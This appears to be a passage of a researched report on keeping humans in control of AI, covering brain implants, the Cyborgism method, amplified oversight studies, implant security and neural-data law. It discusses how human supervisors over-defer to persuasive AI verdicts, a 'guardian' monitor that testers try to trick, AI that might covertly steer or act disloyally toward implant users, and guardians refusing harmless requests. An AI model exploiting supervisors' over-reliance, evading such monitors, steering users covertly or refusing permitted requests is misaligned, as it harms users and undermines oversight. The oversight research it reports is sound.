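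Musk has replied that an AI would find listening to human speech like talking to a tree. Slow communication does matter when an AI makes decisions faster than a person can review them, but giving the verdict usually takes only a small part of the review time. If a person needs five seconds to read and consider each decision and one second to answer, she can review ten a minute. An implant that cut the answer to a tenth of a second would raise that to just under 12.

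### Can implants raise the speed enough?

Bostrom made three main objections to using implants to enhance healthy people:

- A healthy person would need a large benefit to justify the risks of surgery.
- The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the brain has a large area for interpreting them. Nobody needs a cable in the head to use the Internet.
- More incoming data would not make people think faster unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it improved too. That is most of the brain, so the device would have to be an artificial general intelligence, which could work equally well outside the skull.

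Defenders can reasonably reply that surgery may become safer or unnecessary, but this answers only the first objection. They can also reply that the brain might learn to use a new source of signals, as an infant learns to see. Bostrom anticipated this second reply and asked why, if the brain can learn to interpret an arbitrary pattern sent to the cortex, one wouldn't show the same pattern to the eye instead.

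That answer is convincing for information going into the brain. The eye doesn't help get information out, but the estimate of about ten bits per second counts against Musk's argument there, unless the brain forms intentions faster than that and implants can read them.

How long an implant would let its user keep up with AI also depends on how fast AI improves. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially. If that ability doubled every year and had just matched people's, an implant that made its user eight times as capable would let her keep up for three years. She would then need another eightfold improvement every three years.

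Kitamura argues that implants have a further limit, because any processing that directly determines whether a person consents must happen in the person's own brain. A machine can prepare the decision, but the brain still has to handle the information it exchanges with the machine. So however powerful the machine is, the person can genuinely consent to only a limited number of decisions.

This is a mathematical model without data, and its conclusion depends mostly on its assumption about consent. People can validly consent to an operation without knowing everything the surgeon knows, but they need some reason to trust the surgeon, and the surgeon can't consent for them. Kitamura's remedy is to add laboratory-grown brain tissue, which would count as part of the brain. The model assumes that this tissue could grow without limit and that adding more would put the person's identity at greater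 risk. Someone who accepted enough tissue to keep up with AI might therefore no longer be the person it was meant to keep in control.

### Whose goals would govern?

Musk bases his optimism on an analogy with the brain. In his account, the limbic system supplies basic drives, the more intelligent cortex works largely to satisfy them, and AI could be a third layer that serves both. This simplifies how the brain works, but it is a useful illustration of how a more intelligent part can serve a less intelligent one.

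However, the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither survives without the other. A company trains the AI layer separately, possibly in part for profit, and can replace it without changing the user. The analogy therefore gives little reason to expect the AI to serve its user as the cortex serves the limbic system. When a user and an AI share control of a cursor or a robotic arm, a user whose signal is faint can lose control even if the AI's commands are given little weight.

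Bostrom also considered enhancing people as a way to obtain a superintelligence with acceptable motives. This has an advantage over building a mind from nothing, because it starts with someone who already has such motives. But he warned that a large increase in intelligence could change them. The enhanced person's approval of her new goals would be poor evidence that she had kept the old ones.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* defends merging people with AI as a necessity. It argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", and that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. These claims, if right, are a good reason to want brain interfaces to work, but they aren't evidence that the interfaces would leave people in charge.

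The companies' stated aims are more modest than Musk's argument. Neuralink describes its mission as restoring autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and unlocking "human potential tomorrow". Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 with money from OpenAI. Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". It hopes to connect with nerve cells through molecules instead of electrodes, and to use ultrasound to avoid placing implants in brain tissue. That would address the risk of surgery, but neither company explains in its mission statement how a person joined to a more capable AI would stay in control of it.

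Present technology is also far from merging people with AI. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, uses his implant to control a cursor. Vance describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain", but controlling a cursor does not test whether a person can direct a system that thinks faster than they do.

### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism* (2023), an essay by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus on the forum LessWrong, proposed joining people to AI without surgery. Kees and janus wanted to speed up research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their "cyborg" is a person who works so closely with a language model that its output becomes part of the person's thinking, while the person's preferences alone determine where that thinking goes. This later use of the word is close to the consultants' use.

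The method uses a base model, which is a language model that has not been further trained to act as a helpful assistant. It continues whatever text the user supplies, such as a story or a discussion between scientists, but it tends to drift off topic, contradict itself and produce something different on every attempt. A company that sells an assistant has to treat these as faults. Kees and janus saw the variety as an advantage, because a researcher looking for ideas can keep the best output and discard the rest. If one continuation in 20 contains a good idea, someone who reads 50 has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one.

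To make this practical, janus built Loom, a program that displays text as a branching tree. A user works through a document as follows:

1. The user writes an opening, and the model produces several continuations.
2. The user reads them, chooses one and discards or keeps the others.
3. The user may change a few words, or only half a sentence.
4. The model continues from there, and the user can return to any earlier branch.

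Loom can also show the probability the model assigned to each word. This helps users learn how the model behaves and predict where a given opening will lead.

In an account of this way of working, janus described generating from fewer than five to more than 100 continuations, and usually choosing again within a paragraph. The largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300. Most of janus's influence came from choosing among continuations, and janus wrote very little.

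Ashby measured selection in bits, and by that measure the person's influence is small. Choosing one of five continuations conveys about 2.3 bits, so four choices on a page convey about 9. A page of 300 words carries roughly 1,500 bits, at one bit per character. The person's few bits may determine the direction of the argument, just as a driver's small turns of the wheel determine the route. But the model supplies nearly everything else, including the options the person chooses from.

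### Why they did not want an agent

Kees and janus argued for leaving the model without goals of its own. To turn a base model into an agent, engineers have to make it pursue goals, stay on track and behave reliably. A dangerous AI would need the same abilities, so better research assistants would bring dangerous agents closer. The same applies to systems that only answer questions or follow orders, because they need nearly the same abilities.

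They also thought that agents would be poor substitutes for researchers until shortly before the agents became dangerous, leaving little time to benefit from them. Besides, the additional training narrows the range of text a model can produce and may give the model preferences that influence the work in ways its user cannot see.

The obvious objection is that people find agents more useful. Kees and janus acknowledged this by comparing an agent to a missile that steers itself. Engineers can improve a missile's shape and the way people aim it, but it becomes much more accurate when it can steer itself. They also saw that a tool like Loom would record thousands of human choices, and that someone would be tempted to train a model on those choices to replace the person.

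Kees and janus thought the weakest part of their plan was that it might help the wrong research. A method that helps people think about alignment could equally help people build more powerful AI. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and restricting access to the tools, but expected these measures to work less well as the tools became more useful.

### Who is steering?

Readers of *Cyborgism* questioned whether the person would be in charge. One objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person stays in control of the cyborg they become part of. Another argued that steering also happens inside the model, so the unqualified claim that only the human steers is false.

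These are serious objections, because a person can select only from what the model offers. If every continuation assumes a plan will succeed, choosing among them won't reveal that the plan is bad. A user can write a different opening, but she first has to notice what is missing.

The model can also affect its user's state of mind. One reader who had worked in a similar way said he lost the boundary between his own thoughts and the generated text, and warned about lost sleep and about models that continue negative thinking. In reply, janus said that seeing several continuations at once had helped because it showed how arbitrary each one was, but janus was still affected by passages that felt true. Comparing alternatives is a sensible protection against a single persuasive answer, but it is weaker when they all come from one model.

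Speed is another problem. One reader cited Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that cannot be sped up limits the overall gain. If a researcher spends 40 per cent of her time on reading and judgement, even an infinitely fast model can make her only 2.5 times as productive. The reader would have been very surprised if the method had increased the pace of research by 50 per cent.

The essay's only substantial evidence of the method's value is janus's own account. janus admits that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research. The benefits were mostly indirect, such as understanding how language models behave and noticing odd behaviour that others missed. This could help with oversight, since someone who knows how a system usually behaves is better placed to notice when its behaviour changes. But one enthusiast's experience cannot show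 how much other researchers would gain. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to the idea, reports that two programmes for new AI safety researchers took it up in 2023.

### Research led by AI

AI companies have since gone in the direction Kees and janus warned against. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise the work. The figure is uncertain because it comes from Anthropic's own measure, with its own models as raters, and leading a quarter of the work is not the same as producing a quarter of the progress.

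Even so, it suggests that agents can do a lot of research without a person choosing every paragraph. This weakens the practical case for Cyborgism, because a researcher who insists on making each choice will probably get less done than one who delegates. But it doesn't refute the warning about danger. Kees and janus expected agents to become very useful shortly before they became a serious threat, and we can't tell from their usefulness alone whether that threat is near. As Claude leads more of the research, it matters more whether its supervisors can tell good work from bad.

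### AI help for supervisors

*Amplified oversight* is Google DeepMind's term for using AI to help people supervise AI, including systems that outperform them at the task. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects this to work best when people and AI have different strengths. It also warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which would remove the benefit of involving them.

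Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each labelled accurate or inaccurate by careful human raters. An AI fact-checker checked each sentence 50 times. Each time, it divided the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict.

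The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. People from an online recruitment site were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the majority vote. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

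The researchers then divided new ratings of difficult sentences among ten groups, one without help and nine with different kinds of help. The table compares several of these kinds of help to having none, again for the 280 sentences.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No reliable change |
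| Verdict only | More accurate | No reliable change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposing arguments | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Only the search results with quotations, which left people to draw their own conclusions, reliably improved overall accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right up to 86 per cent of the time if the AI was right, but they followed it too often when it was wrong. The opposing arguments may have failed because they contained twice as much text as any other kind of help.

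A larger group using the quotations reached 84.5 per cent by majority vote on the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. That is impressive for people working with an AI that was better than they were. But some of the improvement probably came from practice, because many of these people could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, practised people working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 per cent. By then the quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and people who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those who had no help.

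The division of work also means that people never see more than half of the AI's errors, because those are on sentences where it was confident. The AI made about 236 errors in the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people checked. More help with the uncertain sentences would not catch the rest. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

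### Later tests

The gain did shrink when researchers tried a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception as well as facts. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and combining its answers with people's raised this to just 69.3 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were.

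Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the AI's 37.7. But most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. People did not become reliably better at rejecting wrong ones, which is a supervisor's job. Dividing questions into smaller parts helped with long documents but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether someone in it was deceiving.

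*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) focused on tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Committees of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet, one of the AI models, was right 65.3 per cent of the time. The committees and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

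None of the methods came close to that on average. Across 260 ways of choosing between the human and the AI answer, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two alone. Help often worsened results in the cases that mattered most. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7 per cent of the time, but committees that saw three candidate answers from it were right 20.6 per cent of the time. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 81.2 per cent.

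Shi and colleagues did not assign people to the kinds of help in a way that would establish cause, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. The pattern still fits automation bias and the over-reliance in the fact-checking experiment. The researchers did not test showing people only evidence, which had worked best in that experiment. Rishub Jain worked on all three studies, so the approach also needs tests by people who did not help develop it.

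One result does support keeping people involved. Human errors overlapped with AI errors less than the errors of the two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, overlapped with each other. A company that replaced its human supervisors with a second AI could therefore miss errors that people would have caught. People may also be the only authority on some questions, such as what they want in a situation nobody has faced before.

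### Comparing the proposals

| | Merging through implants | Cyborgism | AI help for supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must still do | Form goals and recognize thoughts or actions that are not their own | Judge each continuation and notice what is missing | Weigh evidence and reject a wrong answer |
| If AI becomes much faster | The person's thinking remains slow | The person has to read every step, so the work stays slow | People can check selected cases, but others go through unseen |
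| Evidence | Implants restore communication, with no test of control over advanced AI | Mainly one user's account | One clear improvement in fact-checking, little or none in broader tests |

AI help for supervisors is the most promising of the three proposals because it has the best evidence and is the only one that doesn't require a person to take part in everything the AI does. It also needs no surgery, so a company can drop any help that turns out to mislead people. Cyborgism may still suit work in which one good idea matters more than speed, and what its users learn about a model's habits could make them better supervisors.

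Checking only selected cases can still take a lot of labour. In the fact-checking experiment, about 15 per cent of the sentences went to people. If an AI produced 10,000 sentences a day, and six people checked each uncertain sentence, each working at about 15 sentences an hour, the checking would take nearly 600 hours of labour a day. A system ten times as fast would need ten times as many hours, unless the company sent a smaller share of sentences to people. Sending a smaller share would be safe only if the AI's confidence had become a better guide to its errors.

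Supervisors also have to decide in time. At 15 checks an hour, each check takes four minutes, while an agent may act within seconds. As with an implant user's agent, a company can limit the approval requirement to actions that could do serious harm, such as changing another AI's training. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, so a company racing competitors will be tempted to require it less often.

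## Who can read, change or switch off an implant

An implant user may be able to stop an AI agent but still have little say over the implant itself. Other people may be able to read its recordings, change its settings, send commands through it or stop maintaining it. These powers matter most to people who depend on an implant to speak, as T15 does.

### Reading unspoken speech

Speech implants record from the brain area that drives the lips and tongue, and they may also pick up private thoughts. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, published in *Cell* in 2025, found clear traces of imagined speech in this area, whereas *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* considered it likely that imagined speech largely bypasses it. The *Cell* study also tested whether an implant picks up words that nobody has asked the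 user to imagine.

In one test, T12 had to remember three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then move a joystick in those directions. Many people would do this by silently repeating the words. A decoder could identify each arrow from activity in her speech area more often than chance. It could not do so when she had to remember only one arrow, or a path drawn as a line. This suggests the decoder had picked up silent words rather than preparations to move her hand. The effect was weaker in another participant, T16.

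Participants T15 and T16 also counted the shapes of one colour in a grid. A decoder that could choose only number words produced higher numbers as the count went on. When the researchers asked participants to think of something like a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were mostly gibberish. The researchers could detect some private speech but could not transcribe free thought.

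The implants also registered words that participants heard. When T16 listened to one of seven possible words, a program identified it correctly 92.1 per cent of the time. Recordings from an implant might therefore contain traces of what visitors say, even though they have not agreed to be recorded.

The researchers tried two safeguards:

- For systems that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder on imagined sentences as well and labelled those as silence. It then largely ignored imagined speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before. They tested this only on existing recordings.
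- For systems that decode imagined speech, they kept the decoder locked until the user imagined a keyword. In live tests with T12, the system correctly detected the keyword, or its absence, 98.75 per cent of the time.

The figure of 98.75 per cent is consistent with 79 correct decisions out of 80, and the true rate could be as low as 93 per cent. At one error in 80, a system that checked 400 phrases a day would make five mistakes a day. A false unlocking is more serious than a missed keyword because it could reveal something private.

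Both safeguards limit what a decoder produces, but the electrodes still record the same signals. Anyone with the raw recordings could train another decoder without the safeguards. Users normally see only the decoded words, while the maker or research team can store and analyse the signals. Clinicians see whatever the maker's software shows them. The state can demand data through the courts. In 2017, a judge in Ohio allowed prosecutors to use data from a man's pacemaker in an arson case.

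### Changing settings and sending commands

Clinicians usually choose an implant's settings, and patients may adjust them within limits. The maker writes the software, so one update can change how the device behaves for every user. The maker needs regulators' approval to sell a device or make major changes to it, but regulators don't normally adjust anyone's settings.

A stimulator can send commands into the brain, and a decoder can turn brain signals into movements and sentences, some of which an AI may have completed. A remote connection, like the one Clynes and Kline wanted for a space traveller's medication, can help a patient who is far from a clinic, but it could also let an intruder in.

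Security faults have left some heart implants open to tampering. In 2017, the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States, because someone nearby with suitable equipment could have changed their pacing or drained their batteries. In 2019, it warned that the wireless link of some Medtronic defibrillators neither encrypted data nor checked who was sending commands. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an intruder in either case.

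*Brainjacking* (2016), by Pycroft and colleagues, examines how similar faults could affect brain stimulators. It describes hypothetical attacks in which an intruder stops the treatment, causes pain or alters a patient's emotions. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) add that device makers buy chips from many suppliers, and that a compromised chip could copy brain data or subtly bias a device's output. They recommend limiting what each chip can do and which other chips it can communicate with.

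Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-capable medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security faults. This requirement does not usually cover older implants unless the maker seeks approval for a changed version.

Tighter security could also lock out an emergency doctor if the implant accepts commands only from the patient's own clinic. Requiring the doctor to hold a programming device against the patient's skin would keep out an intruder across the room, but not one at the bedside. An off switch is another safeguard, but a person who speaks through an implant would be unable to speak after using it.

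### When the maker ends support

A user can stop using an implant, and a surgeon can often remove it, but usually only the maker can keep it working. Second Sight, a California company, made the Argus II for people blinded by a disease of the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a body-worn processor, which controlled 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patches of light that helped some of them find a doorway or follow a kerb.

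*Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) describes what happened to more than 350 people who used Second Sight's implants. The company stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to work on a brain implant. In 2020 it nearly went bankrupt and laid off most of its staff. When a Dutch user, Jeroen Perk, broke his processor that year, the company could not repair it and he had to look for parts himself. Another user, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan, but the company did not provide the safety information for an MRI, so he had a different kind of scan.

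These implants became useless without anyone attacking or removing them. The FDA had approved the Argus II but had no general power to make a company keep supplying parts. Losing a working implant can also be distressing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant warned her of seizures. When its maker collapsed, doctors removed the implant, and she described the removal as "taking away a part of me".

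Regulators could require makers to deposit their software and repair instructions with an independent body, which would release them if the maker stopped supporting the implant. Someone would still have to pay to maintain the software. Suppose that one engineer could keep an abandoned device's software running for $200,000 a year. The annual cost per person would be about $570 with 350 users, but $10,000 with 20. Makers could pay into a fund before they sell the first implant, although this would raise the price and might discourage small companies from treating rare conditions.

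### The rules in late 2026

| Rule | Binding? | Whom it addresses | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | No | Governments, research organizations and companies | No penalties |
| Chile's constitution | Yes | The state and anyone who threatens the rights it protects | Leaves the details to later laws |
| Neural-data laws in five US states | Yes, but Vermont's only from 2028 | Mainly companies that handle consumers' data | Much medical data, and AI that acts on brain signals |
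| US MIND Act | No, only a bill | The Federal Trade Commission and other federal agencies | No new duties for companies |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From 2027 or 2028 | Mainly makers of high-risk AI systems | Privacy and continued support |

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the broadest of these texts, entered into force on 12 November 2025, according to Smedley (2025). It covers a device's whole life, from design to disposal (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*). It urges governments to protect mental privacy and to prevent misuse by businesses and employers (CADE, *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*).

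The recommendation also calls for protection of other data that reveal mental states. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026) gives an example in which a headset records a signal, software infers that the wearer is distracted, and another system classifies her as unsuitable for a job. She may have agreed to the recording without agreeing to either inference.

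In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that the company kept his brain data and that he could not export them without a paid account. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to review the device. The ruling shows that a user can enforce the protection, but it concerned a headset that recorded data, not AI that acted on them.

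California, Colorado, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont protect neural data by law. California's law covers implants as well as wearable devices, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *California on the Forefront of Tackling AI Risks to Consumers* (2024). Vermont's law applies to companies that process neural data from at least 3,000 consumers a year, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). These companies need the user's consent, and even then may process the data only as reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected them for. A company that sells a meditation headband, for example, probably couldn't use the recordings to target advertisements.

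Vermont's law exempts much of the data covered by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, so it may not apply to companies that supply implants through hospitals. Medical privacy rules still protect patients' records. Only the state's attorney general can enforce Vermont's law, so users cannot sue under it.

A Vermont bill would have prohibited electronic devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent, but legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) still recognizes a right to protection from "unauthorized access to or manipulation of an individual's brain activity", but provides no way to enforce it. An advisory council has until January 2027 to propose further protections.

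In September 2025, three US senators introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act, which would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year to report on how neural data should be protected. In May 2026, the bill-tracking website PolicyRisk listed no recorded vote on it. The FTC can already pursue companies for unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. But Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, points out that the agency has to judge each case separately and cannot regulate medical devices, which are the FDA's responsibility.

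### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with control more directly than the privacy laws do. It requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, guard against relying too much on its output (automation bias), disregard that output and stop the system safely. AI that controls an implant will usually count as high-risk, because an independent body has to assess such implants before they go on sale.

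The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the Act had delayed makers' duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The original deadline for those products was August 2027. Existing law on medical devices continues to apply in the meantime.

Article 14 does not require the person overseeing a system to be the patient. Hospitals must assign competent people to oversee any high-risk system they use, but the Act does not place this duty on someone who uses one privately at home. A clinician who reviews records monthly may find a recurring fault, but cannot stop a robotic arm as it moves towards the wrong cup. Article 14 could also leave part of a combined system uncovered. If an implant passes a decoded request to a general chatbot, the implant may count as high-risk while the chatbot does not.

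Since February 2025, another part of the Act has banned AI that distorts people's behaviour through techniques they are not aware of, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover an implant that steered a user into ruinous purchases, but probably not one that made the user slightly more inclined to choose its maker's products.

### AI with a duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a stricter rule for AI that interprets brain signals and acts on them. They want it to act as a fiduciary, which means it must put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. They propose this because users cannot check how the AI has interpreted their brain signals. It may act within milliseconds, and it may use signals they are unaware of.

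They describe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Loyalty would forbid a company to favour itself or an advertiser over the user. Care would require thorough testing and support for the user's own decisions, while confidentiality would limit who receives brain data. To build these duties in:

1. One model decodes the brain signals and proposes actions.
2. A separate "guardian" model compares each action or transfer of data with written rules and blocks those that break them.
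3. Experts such as doctors and lawyers train the guardian by judging its decisions in simulated cases.
4. Testers try to trick it, and outside reviewers check whether its behaviour changes over time.

The guardian would also limit the use of signals that precede a conscious decision. If a paralysed man's brain activity suggested that he was about to reach for a glass, the system could prepare the robotic arm to respond more readily, but it could not move the arm until he consciously decided to reach. This limit is sensible, though it requires a decoder that can reliably distinguish a decision from the brain activity that precedes it.

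Technical checks alone would not be enough, because the company that builds the guardian can also weaken it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose a law that would impose the three duties on any business that handles neural data and require it to explain substantial AI decisions. A separate trust could hold the data and let the business use them only in the users' interests. The legal duty would fall on the business, which, unlike an AI model, has money to pay damages.

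They acknowledge that an AI trained to improve a measure of health might raise the measure in a way the patient would reject, that an impostor might persuade it to release data, and that it might refuse too many harmless requests. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, two of which are disloyal. A guardian that catches 90 per cent of disloyal actions but wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the others would miss one disloyal action every five days. It would also block about four loyal actions a day, about twice as many as the disloyal ones it stopped, and the user might well switch the guardian off.

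A loyal AI could also become paternalistic. If a user wants to give her recordings to a researcher the AI rates as untrustworthy, refusing would protect her data but override her choice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest the AI should warn her, ask questions if she seems confused or under pressure, and then let her decide. This is better than refusing, but an AI that judged confusion from her brain activity could be wrong about that too.

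The guardian may also repeat the decoder's mistakes, as may a confirmation that passes through the same decoder. So it would be better at preventing the sale of data, where the rule is clear, than at confirming what someone meant.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal for online platforms, arguing that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests can conflict with those of users. The data trust would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because the company would still design the AI. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report no test of a working guardian, so their proposal better explains what companies should owe users than it shows that software can ensure they provide it.

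### Are new neurorights necessary?

"Neurorights" are proposed human rights that would specifically protect the brain and mind, such as a right to mental privacy. Supporters argue that people cannot control everything their brain signals reveal, so ordinary consent offers too little protection. They also want protection against changes to the mind, which privacy law was not designed to prevent.

A citizens' jury in the United Kingdom reached a similar view about brain data. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* reports that the jury's 20 members were surprised that such data do not automatically receive the extra protection British law gives to some sensitive information, and that they supported a new legal category. Twenty people are too few to represent the country, but they had time to consider the question, and their surprise suggests that others may also overestimate their protection.

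Opponents reply that existing law already protects privacy, freedom of thought and a patient's right to refuse treatment. The Emotiv case partly supports them, since European privacy law already gives people a right to have their data deleted in many circumstances. A separate legal category for neural data can also be too broad, because it includes much data that Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025) considers harmless on its own. It can be too narrow as well, because companies can learn a great deal about people's mental activity from other data, as Solove argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026). For example, a law limited to neural data does not protect a worker whose employer infers depression from her messages.

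The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for regulating uses, partly to avoid obstructing basic research. This is the better approach to reading brain data, because a ban on using inferred mental states to dismiss workers would apply whether the employer inferred them from a headband or from messages. In August 2026, California legislators were considering a narrower bill that would forbid employers to collect brain data except for safety, according to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026).

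The case for new law is stronger when AI acts on brain signals. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argues in *Governing neuro-AI* that data rules are not enough for systems that infer mental states and adapt their influence in response. It also cautions that many of these abilities remain unevenly developed. Neither medical approval nor consent to data collection clearly protects people from covert steering, so an enforceable ban on it, whatever the degree of harm, would fill a gap. Calling the ban a neuroright would add little unless users could go to court over a breach.

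Second Sight's users needed spare parts, technical information and someone with a duty to provide them. A right to mental privacy would not have helped, because they could lose a working implant even if the company never misused their data or manipulated their brains.
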